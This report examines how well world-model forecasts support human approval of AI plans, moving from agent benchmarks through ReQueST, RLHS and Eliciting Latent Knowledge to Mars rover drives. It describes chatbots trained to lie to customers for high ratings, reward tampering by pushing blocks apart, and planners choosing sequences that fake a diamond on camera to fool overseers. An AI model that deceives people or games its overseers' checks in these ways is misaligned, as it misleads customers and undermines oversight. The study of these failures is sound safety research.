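Rollouts can still reveal dangers. Choromanski and colleagues added hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace and had the model predict what would happen. In the predictions, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted. A predicted accident is therefore a good reason to stop and test a plan. A rollout without one is weaker evidence of safety, because the same model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and was poor at predicting contact between the gripper and small objects.

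### What software agents gain from seeing ahead

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested how much an agent would gain from perfect forecasts. At each step the agent proposed three actions. The researchers saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out each action, took real screenshots of the result and restored the state. The agent could see what would actually happen up to three steps ahead before choosing.

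With one mid-sized model and a limit of 15 steps, the agent completed 43.8 percent of everyday computer tasks without seeing ahead. Seeing true screenshots from one step ahead raised this to 44.7 percent, and from two steps ahead to 48.0 percent. Written predictions gave between 40.1 and 44.9 percent. Written tutorials for the tasks helped more, raising completion to 51.7 percent, and with them even true screenshots gave no significant further gain.

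The agents most often failed because they looked at an accurate screenshot of an unfinished task, judged the task complete and stopped. They also repeated actions that the screenshots showed would fail. Another AI model categorized the failures, so their relative frequencies are approximate. An overseer who approves a plan because the agent reports that its rollout completes the task is relying on the kind of judgement that most often caused the agents to fail.

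Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for phone apps in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*. They trained a program to rank possible actions from the current screen alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.17 to 0.18 higher than the agent's own confidence did. Adding predicted screens to the program's input changed its score by less than 0.001. Such screens might still help an overseer who has never used the app, but neither study tested human overseers.

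A forecast may be more useful just before an irreversible step. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout before buying anything in the online shop. If the model predicted the right purchase, the agent bought the item; otherwise it kept shopping. With up to 50 checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 percent with up to 50. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks changed how the agents behaved. The selection effect may also have contributed, because an agent with up to 50 checks has more chances to find a wrong purchase that the model mistakenly predicts to be right.

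### When agents decide whether to simulate

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues offered nine AI models a world model as an optional tool. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve a box-pushing puzzle. They could test any move in an exact copy of the environment before making it, so the forecasts were accurate and any harm came from how the models used them. The researchers also tested the models without the tool and, separately, with instructions to simulate before every move. The table shows average success for five of the nine models.

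| Model | Episodes in which it chose to simulate | Success without the tool | Success with optional use | Success with required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |

Optional access to the simulation tool lowered average success for six of the nine models and raised it slightly for two. The study's abstract reports a loss of up to 5 percent, but Llama-4-Maverick lost eight percentage points. For questions about pictures, a video generator produced the simulations. Most models hardly used the tool on these questions, and GPT-5 never did.

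According to Qian and colleagues, the agents misused about 15 percent of the predicted rollouts. Some misread the result, and others kept replanning without making progress. Many simulated only the option they already preferred. If they preferred it because of a wrong belief, the simulation could seem to confirm that belief. Agents succeeded less often in episodes with more simulations, though harder episodes may have prompted more simulations.

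The results for required use probably exaggerate the harm. Each episode had at most 15 turns, and in the published procedure each simulation uses one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 steps, which would leave only about two turns for real moves. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may use forecasts better. But results from Nguyen and colleagues in November 2026 suggest the weakness hasn't disappeared, at least in smaller models.

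The system stored real and simulated outcomes in the same history, which poses a separate problem for overseers. The study's step-by-step procedure marks each entry as real or simulated, but the formulas in the text omit this marker. If an office agent kept such a history without the marker while moving files to a new server, an overseer might not be able to tell which files it had moved and which moves it had only simulated.

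| Action | Recorded result | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 500 files to the new server | 500 files copied | Real computer |
| Compare the copies with the originals | All files match | Simulation |
| Delete the originals | Waiting for approval | – |

Without the last column, an overseer could reasonably approve the deletion even though nobody has compared the files. They would be mistaking a forecast for an observation, and even careful reading would not reveal the error. The agent could make the same error, because it reads the same history before choosing its next action. Marking every entry solves this only if summaries keep the markers. If the agent shortens the log to "files copied and checked", readers can no longer tell which entries were forecasts and which were observations.

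### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a shorter rollout. With L = 1.2, going from 20 steps to 5 reduces the error bound from 1.87 to 0.07. But the overseer then can't see what happens after the fifth step, and may approve five safe steps of a plan that ends badly. A very short rollout may also add almost nothing, as happened with the one-step screenshots in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

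Another remedy is to average the scores of an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models. When a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans, one model's score for that plan is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Averaging five models cuts this to 1.1 if their errors are independent and of the same typical size. But models trained on the same data share many mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. For example, if the data contain no wet floors, all five may treat a wet floor as dry.

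One of the models may be more useful if it is kept out of the search and scores only the winning plan. The overseer should see this score, which has no selection bias if the model's errors are independent of the errors that made the plan win.

Designers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, for example

penalised score = average score − λ × disagreement between the models

where a larger λ makes the machine more cautious. The penalty steers the search away from plans the models disagree about, but it does nothing when they agree on a mistake. If λ is very large, the machine will hardly try anything new.

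A single model's confidence may be a poor substitute for disagreement among models. In their phone experiments, Tang and colleagues tested whether the world model's confidence could distinguish forecasts that had improved the agent's choice from those that had worsened it. Confidence and a related measure scored between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the predicted screen with the real next screen scored up to 0.75, but the real screen is available only after someone has acted.

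Returning often to real observations has the clearest measured benefit. In the online shop, GPT-4o's replayed plans at first did only 56 percent as well as direct action, but nearly 100 percent as well when the rollouts began with real search results. Chen and colleagues' agent observes again after every action, as a predictive controller does, because its predictions may become less accurate with each step. But new observations can't reverse a purchase or a deletion, and they can lead the agent away from the plan the overseer approved, as with the cart.

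## What people's judgements of simulated futures are worth

Better world models would make forecasts more accurate, but the person giving approval may still misread a forecast, or the forecast may leave out a fact that would have changed their mind. Much of the evidence on how people judge simulated outcomes comes from research on training machines, where simulation is useful because people can rate outcomes such as crashes without those outcomes having to happen.

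### Learning from accidents in a simulator

A machine that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that moves the mistakes into a world model:

1. Record many episodes in the real environment and train a world model on them.
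2. Use the model to produce invented episodes, or *hypothetical trajectories*.
3. Ask a person to label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train a *reward model*, a program that predicts the person's labels and turns them into a score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
6. Deploy the machine with a predictive controller, which plans in the world model and picks the plan with the highest predicted score.

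In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the person's labels would be and p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives the trajectory. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, trajectories unlike any the person has labelled, and those with the lowest and the highest predicted scores.

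The highest-scoring trajectories are the most relevant to approval, because they show what the machine would try to do if someone deployed it now. In one task, a simulated machine had to reach a goal area up and to the right of its starting point. After training on a few demonstrations, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores for going even further up and to the right. The highest-scoring trajectories therefore ended in the far corner, and labelling them neutral corrected the mistake before the machine went there.

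A larger λ makes the trajectories more realistic but less informative. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every step had to follow the world model. One likely reason is that unrealistic pictures are hard to label.

After training with ReQueST in the navigation task, the machine started from the opposite corner, near a trap. The reward model identified every unsafe position, and the machine never entered the trap. Methods that could request labels only for places the machine had visited failed 75 percent of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that they would rarely encounter the trap. When the starting point stayed the same after training, ReQueST did no better than those methods. The labels also came from a program, so the experiments don't measure how well people judge hypothetical trajectories.

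### What human raters did with blurry forecasts

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a first-person view of a 3D arena. The machine had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Rating the forecasts took only another 10 hours. Raters watched short predicted clips and drew a curve under each one, high when the machine was close to an apple and at the very bottom when it was close to the edge.

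The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. A standard learning program ate all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and contractors caused all of them while exploring.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the machine's reward. The standard program learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and it hardly performed the task. With ReQueST, the reward came from people's ratings of forecasts, and the raters marked down any clip in which the machine got close to a block. ReQueST was the only method that produced a machine able to do the task.

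The forecasts were often poor. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told raters to draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening. Zero was also the rating for a harmless view of a wall, so a blurred clip counted as safe even if the machine was about to fall. That may be acceptable in training, where other clips show the edge clearly, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a plan should refuse when the forecast is unclear.

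Rahtz and colleagues wanted to test the finished agent in their world model before releasing it into the arena, but the model wasn't coherent or accurate enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings based on how well the agent did in the arena, which they note would not be an option in a real application. So although the ratings taught the agent useful behaviour, nobody could have approved the agent from forecasts alone.

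World models have improved greatly. In Google's 2025 study of a two-armed robot, people's judgements of predicted videos ranked eight control programs correctly. Sharper video doesn't solve every problem, though. Raters can warn a machine away from an edge because it approaches the edge gradually. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens.

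### Approving a landing from six charts

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, studied a task much closer to approval. Volunteers without special experience played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. In each of ten scenarios, a computer proposed a landing trajectory for a probe and displayed six charts of such things as predicted speed, heating and landing position. The volunteer first decided whether to execute the landing or abort it, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision.

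Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw the conditions behind the forecast (the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry), and some of these also had to answer a question about each condition. Each of these three setups had two groups, one that only looked at the charts and one that had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. The experiment ran twice, with 90 people each time. In the first run the computer's recommendation was always right. In the second it was right in 60 percent of scenarios and failed in a particular kind of weather, which participants had to discover for themselves.

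Before the reliable computer gave its recommendation, the answers of people who had seen only the charts matched it 60 to 85 percent of the time, and the answers of those who had seen the conditions matched it 80 to 95 percent of the time. Matching answers were correct in this run, so seeing the conditions made people more accurate. After the computer gave its recommendation, average agreement rose to about 90 percent regardless of what participants had seen.

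That deference became a problem when the computer was unreliable. The more participants had seen of the conditions, the less often they agreed with a wrong recommendation, but even the best-informed did so around 40 percent of the time. Marking the charts made no statistically significant difference in either run. Seeing the conditions behind the forecast seems to have helped more than studying the forecast more closely, although participants who saw them also reported more mental effort.

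Part of the benefit may have another explanation. Participants who saw the conditions also learned the computer's verdict on them, which was always right. If the computer called the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the contradiction may have revealed the mistake. The groups were also small, about 15 people each. And since no probe ever landed, Srivastava and colleagues had to decide in advance which answers were correct. The study shows how people use a forecast, but it can't show whether their judgements would have been right on Mars.

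### Rating advice before and after the outcome

The landing computer gave its opinion only after participants had formed their own. A chatbot that gives advice has more influence, because the customer's expectations come largely from what it has told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this influence corrupts *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common training method in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

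They distinguish two ways of valuing advice. *Foresight value* is how well the person expects to fare, judging by what they believe after the conversation. *Hindsight value*, as Liang and colleagues define it, is how well a world model expects the person to fare. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the person would do in it, b(s) is the probability the person gives it, and p(s) is the probability the world model gives it.

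Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely says that a cheap model has 8K, and the customer is now 95 percent sure of it. The foresight value of buying it is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

The world model has not read the conversation and puts the chance of 8K at 5 percent. The hindsight value is therefore

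0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9

A chatbot might falsely tell customers that a television has 8K resolution. Training rewards this lie if customers rate the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, but punishes it if they first see a simulated outcome in which the television arrives and turns out not to have 8K.

The shopping experiment worked similarly. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, while the customer had only their own needs and sometimes the prices to go on. A larger language model simulated the customer, chose a product or none, and compared two chatbots' service. *True utility* was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

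With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

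Only unsuitable purchases scored below zero, and none scored below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied with the service.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return the product.

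| Result | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with how well the customer did. An overseer who approves a plan based on an AI system's own description of the result is in a similar position.

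However, these people saw the real outcome, and the ratings used in training came from a language model. The experiment therefore shows that simulated outcomes can make a chatbot more useful to people, but it doesn't directly test how well people judge simulations. In a separate check, the language model's preference matched most human participants' preference in all ten scenarios. The outcome was also simple to simulate, since it mostly depended on whether a product had a certain feature.

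### Why the AI's own forecasts still helped

A chatbot's own model can supply the outcomes that expose its lies because the simulator doesn't receive the conversation. Suppose the simulator gets 20 percent of outcomes wrong at random. An honest recommendation of a suitable television then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a lie that sells an unsuitable one scores −0.6. A more persuasive lie may convince more customers, but it can't change the simulator's error rate. In general, if the simulator is wrong with probability e, honesty scores 1 − 2e and the lie scores 2e − 1, so honesty scores higher whenever the simulator is right more than half the time.

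A simulation also has to run long enough for the consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving is off by at most

γ^(N+1) R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops. A learned model's own errors can grow with every step, so running it for longer may make the overall judgement worse.

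The hindsight method can still miss lies about products the customer didn't buy. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two products had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine, but its true value was only 0.81 (770/950) because the customer had overpaid by $180. In this version of the method, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the alternatives, so training removed much of the incentive to lie about the purchase but not the incentive to lie about the alternatives.

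### When the picture is right and the facts are wrong

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes an influential argument based on this kind of gap. In its hypothetical example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault with a diamond inside and can carry out sequences of actions too complicated for anyone to follow. A world model predicts what the security camera will show after each sequence. People rate the predicted videos, a program learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose video gets the best rating.

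Some action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a convincing fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. They all lead to the same video, so people would approve them all.

In this example, the model predicts exactly what the camera will show and the raters correctly see a diamond on a pedestal, so a more accurate model would make no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system considers 1,000 sequences. Five protect the diamond, 20 only make it look safe on camera, and the other 975 visibly fail. If the system picks at random from the 25 that an overseer would approve, it has an 80 percent chance of picking a deceptive one, even though only 2 percent of all the sequences are deceptive.

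The obvious reply is to install more cameras and other sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but warn that it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the prospect of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Even if a fake diamond must differ from a real one in a way that some test would expose, someone has to think of that test, and running it on the real diamond may be possible only after the system has acted. Another reply is not to build machines that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues worry that such machines could be so effective that somebody would build them anyway.

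Their preferred solution is to draw on the information inside the world model. To predict that a covered camera will show a diamond, the model must in some form contain the information that something will cover the camera. Developers could train an added component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using this information. They would train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

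But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the world model contains. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. In simple cases people are right, so the two give identical answers and training doesn't favor either one. When a fake is well hidden, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make any mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

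### The state of the problem in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center held a competition that rewarded promising ideas. In the first round it considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, the competition had drawn 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the problem remained open.

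The clearest recent result is negative. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI system's own model of the world. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, training that produces a fully capable system will produce one that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce such a system if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data.

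The proof shows that training can't guarantee honesty if it depends only on the system's behaviour and doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well. It doesn't show how often such training would fail. The proof also assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues expected particular difficulty when the variables differ, for instance if the system's model contains no single item that corresponds to "the diamond".

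The proof does not rule out methods that look inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with methods like those in 2025 work on *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to explain another model's internal activity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a different approach. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is. Developers then ask the trained model for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any it met in training. The impossibility result suggests that training can't guarantee this if it looks only at the model's answers.

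### Who selects the forecast

The shopping experiment and the vault seem to lead to opposite conclusions about letting people judge forecasts from an AI system's own world model. In both, the system can't alter the forecast itself. The chatbot's words never reach the simulator, and the vault's planner can't make the world model predict a false picture. But the planner doesn't need to, because it can keep trying action sequences until one leads to a good picture.

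Keeping the forecast independent of the advice therefore prevents persuasion, but it doesn't prevent selection. The chatbot's training also selects, because it favours whatever leads to highly rated simulated outcomes. Selection does no harm if the simulator's errors are random. But suppose the simulator is right about most televisions and treats every model from one brand as having 8K. Steering customers to that brand would score 1 every time, at least as well as honest advice, so training would not discourage it. The dishwasher case is a mild version of the vault, because the chatbot did well on the part of the outcome that the customer saw and badly on the part they didn't.

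ReQueST also selects the forecasts with the highest scores, but it shows them to a person to find out what is wrong with them, and the person's answer changes the scores. This works for flaws that people can see. The raters in the 3D arena could stop the machine from tampering with its reward because they could see the red blocks. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise, and ReQueST would then have the same problem as the vault.

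Scoring the winning plan with a separate world model wouldn't save the diamond either, because a second accurate model would predict the same picture. The overseer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the predicted reading of a scale under the pedestal. If only two of the 20 deceptive sequences happen to produce the right weight, five of the seven sequences that pass both checks protect the diamond, compared with five of the 25 that pass the camera check alone. The benefit shrinks if designers add the scale's reading to the score that the planner maximises, because the search will then look for sequences that fake both the picture and the weight.

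## Mars rover drives approved against a simulation

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California approve forecasts of real drives on Mars and find out afterwards whether the forecasts were right. They can't steer a rover live, because a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way at Mars's average distance of 225 million km, and took about 20 minutes at its distance in December 2025. A rover also generally has to stop moving to communicate, and JPL compares it to a driver who gets at most one phone call a day. In effect, the engineers use the move-and-wait strategy of early remote-control experiments, with one long move per day.

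### One planning day

Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how the team planned drives in spring 2022, when the Perseverance rover covered 5 km in a month. A normal cycle goes like this:

1. After a drive, the rover photographs its surroundings and sends the pictures to Earth with its telemetry, the record of its condition and movements.
2. An analyst looks for faults, checks that all six wheels are on the ground and gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving.
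3. The human drivers, called rover planners, draw a route. They choose the exact path for up to 30 metres, using a 3D model built from the rover's pictures. Beyond that, they place *waypoints*, or intermediate destinations, up to about 120 metres apart on a map made from orbit.
4. Software turns the drawing into commands and simulates the drive. The team reviews the commands and transmits them.
5. The rover drives for up to about four hours. Between waypoints, its self-driving software, AutoNav, finds a way around obstacles.

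The analysts gave only one "No-Go" that month, after a software bug had reset the rover's computer in the middle of a drive.

When the rover sets off, the newest pictures behind the approval are often most of a day old. The approval still works because hardly anything on Mars moves, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as static. For a street or a busy database, an approval based on information that old would be nearly worthless.

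The rover's timetable is less predictable, because activities can take more or less time than planned. Until 2023, the team fixed the times in advance. Chien, Francis and Gaines report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that onboard software has adjusted these times since 5 October 2023, based on current conditions and how long activities actually take. This has significantly reduced the rover's idle time, but it means the team no longer approves an exact schedule.

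### When the rover is unsure where it is

AutoNav is good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes, but it doesn't recognise sand, so planners mark sand and similar hazards on the map as *keep-out zones* (Verma 2022, *First Multiple-Sol Drive on Mars for NASA's Perseverance Rover*). These zones protect the rover only if it can locate itself on the map, and small errors in its position estimate add up as it drives. The rover therefore enlarges each zone by the current uncertainty in its position. A 40-metre corridor between two zones narrows to 10 metres when the uncertainty is 15 metres, and closes when the uncertainty reaches 20 metres.

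This happened in March 2022, on the last day of a three-day plan. The route led between two craters whose rims the planners had marked as keep-out zones. After about 470 metres, the enlarged zones blocked the way and the rover stopped, as the team had expected. Its position was no longer known precisely enough to guarantee that it would stay out of the craters. The planners used new pictures to work out its position and send it through.

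A few weeks later, the team planned drives without knowing where the rover was, because the previous day's data hadn't arrived. The plan had to work from any point along the earlier route, so the planners sent the old waypoints again with new ones added, and the rover used a stored counter to resume at the right one. It covered 699.9 metres over three Martian days. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, this was the longest distance the rover had driven without human review.

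Position errors may soon matter much less. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover's estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 metres on long drives. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to match its panoramas to orbital maps and find its position to within about 25 centimetres. It runs the computation at least twice and rejects the new position if the results differ. In one test, it rejected a position over a difference of one millimetre, which led the team to find damaged computer memory. With this system, one approval could cover much longer drives, and therefore more ground that no person has seen from the surface.

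### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints chosen by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and data on the terrain's slope to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

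The engineers ran these commands through a *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

A count of half a million variables is little evidence of how well the simulation represents the ground. If the terrain model classifies a soft ripple as firm, all the variables can look normal while the forecast is wrong.

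Anthropic describes only one change to Claude's route, and it concerned sand. The engineers had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, that showed ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic says that only minor changes were necessary, but doesn't list the others. JPL states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, which can't be entirely right if the engineers also had these pictures. The correction seems to have come from people with a better observation, and neither Anthropic nor JPL says that the digital twin found a problem.

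The approved plan left many decisions to the rover. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the second drive on an orbital image. Human drivers planned the first short stretch from the rover's own pictures, and Claude's waypoints guided the rest. Boxes on the image mark *keep-in zones*, the only areas where the self-driving software could choose a route. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the rover built a height map within these zones from data it collected as it drove, and continually compared several possible paths. The engineers had therefore approved waypoints and boundaries, much like the corridor for the cart, but not the rover's exact path.

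According to NASA's description of the image, which gives no measurements, the planned and actual tracks were very close. AutoNav apparently had little need to detour. This suggests the route was a good one, but a close match was also likely on easy ground, and the keep-in zones would have prevented large departures from the plan.

Two drives are too few to establish how reliably Claude plans routes. Even if one in five of its routes led to a failure, two drives would both succeed 64 percent of the time. The engineers' review and AutoNav may also have prevented failures that Claude's waypoints would have caused. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. NASA was still testing the tool as of August 2026, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

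### Opportunity in the sand

An older rover, Opportunity, shows what can happen when nothing checks the forecast during a drive. JPL's *Rover Team Tests Mars Moves on Earth* (May 2005) describes a 90-metre drive planned for 26 April. After about 40 metres, the wheels began to slip in a ripple of soft sand about 30 centimetres tall and 2.5 metres wide, but they kept spinning for the rest of the planned distance. The rover stopped only after a turn at the end of the drive, when it detected that it hadn't turned properly.

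A slide from JPL (2009) describes the last part of the drive as 50 metres of "blind driving" that made only 2 metres of progress. Based on its wheel rotations, Opportunity had reached the 90-metre mark, but it was actually at about 42 metres.

The forecast was wrong about how the sand would behave. The approval wasn't stale, because the ripple had been there all along. The team had good reason to expect no trouble, since Opportunity had already crossed dozens of ripples. This one was a little taller and steeper, with a slope of about 15 degrees on part of its face.

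The first attempt to forecast the rescue was also misleading, because the test sand gave better grip than the sand on Mars. Engineers put a test rover on Earth into a similar position in sand they already had, and it drove out easily even when buried up to its belly. They then mixed more than two tons of play sand, clay powder and diatomaceous earth, a powder used in swimming pool filters, and compared the mixture's behaviour with pictures of the wheels and tracks on Mars. In this mixture, the test rover escaped only after some wheel-spinning.

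The real rover needed much more. In one 11-day period, eight drives moved it 26 centimetres while its wheels turned far enough to cover 46 metres, according to JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune*. Universe Today reports that the wheels turned through 192 metres in total before the rover gained enough traction to move about one metre. JPL's *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune* puts the whole recovery at more than five weeks of planning, testing and carefully monitored driving.

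### Stopping when the wheels and the cameras disagree

A *slip check* can catch this kind of failure much earlier. It relies on two estimates of the rover's movement. *Wheel odometry* works out how far the rover should have gone from the turning of its wheels. *Visual odometry* compares features in successive pictures to measure how far it really went. Chiu and colleagues give the formula that Perseverance uses:

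slip = |position from wheels − position from pictures| / distance from wheels

The wheel-based position is a forecast that assumes a good grip, and slip is the error in that forecast as a share of the expected distance. Opportunity covered only 2 of its last 50 expected metres, so its slip was (50 − 2)/50, or 96 percent. The team sets a slip limit, and the rover stops if the measured slip exceeds it. In October 2005, Opportunity was due to drive 45 metres with a slip limit of 40 percent, but it stopped after the first 5 metres because it measured a slip of 44.5 percent.

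How much damage a slip check prevents depends on how often it runs. Suppose a rover checks every 5 metres with a limit of 40 percent, and its wheels suddenly lose all grip 3 metres into one interval. The slip for that interval is 2/5, or 40 percent, which does not exceed the limit, so the rover continues. The next check shows 100 percent slip and stops the rover after 7 metres of useless digging, far less than 50.

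Opportunity got stuck again in May 2006. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that this time the rover ended the drive itself when it detected that it was making no progress, and its front wheels dug in only slightly. But *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) mentions almost 24 metres of wheel spin with very little progress, so the rover may have stopped rather late.

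Frequent checks used to slow rovers down. Rankin and colleagues report that earlier rovers sometimes drove 4 to 10 times more slowly with autonomous driving on, because their computers took so long to process pictures. Perseverance takes a pair of pictures about every metre and can process them while driving at nearly its full speed of 4.2 centimetres per second. The older Curiosity rover also used visual odometry for more than 87 percent of its driving in its first nine years, according to Maimone, Patel and colleagues (2022).

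The check can fail if the pictures show too few features to track, as may happen on smooth sand. On Spirit and Opportunity, the software then kept its initial estimate, which normally came from the wheels and motion sensors, so a slip check had nothing independent to compare it with. Even a perfect check can detect slipping only after it starts.

It would be better to forecast slip before the rover reaches the sand. Tech Briefs describes a simulation for Spirit and Opportunity that predicted slip on slopes. After each drive, engineers could adjust it to bring its predicted positions closer to the actual ones. Chiu and colleagues used data from 45 km of Perseverance's driving to train a model that predicts slip from pictures. The data contained few cases of severe slip, partly because people and AutoNav had steered the rover away from ground that looked dangerous. The model therefore learned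 which ground slipped more than other ground, and treated features the rover had avoided as examples of bad ground.

For each patch of ground, the model estimates a middle value for slip (q50), a low value (q10) and a high value (q90). The true slip should fall below the low value 10 percent of the time and below the high value 90 percent of the time. The patch's cost is

max(q90 − q10, q50)

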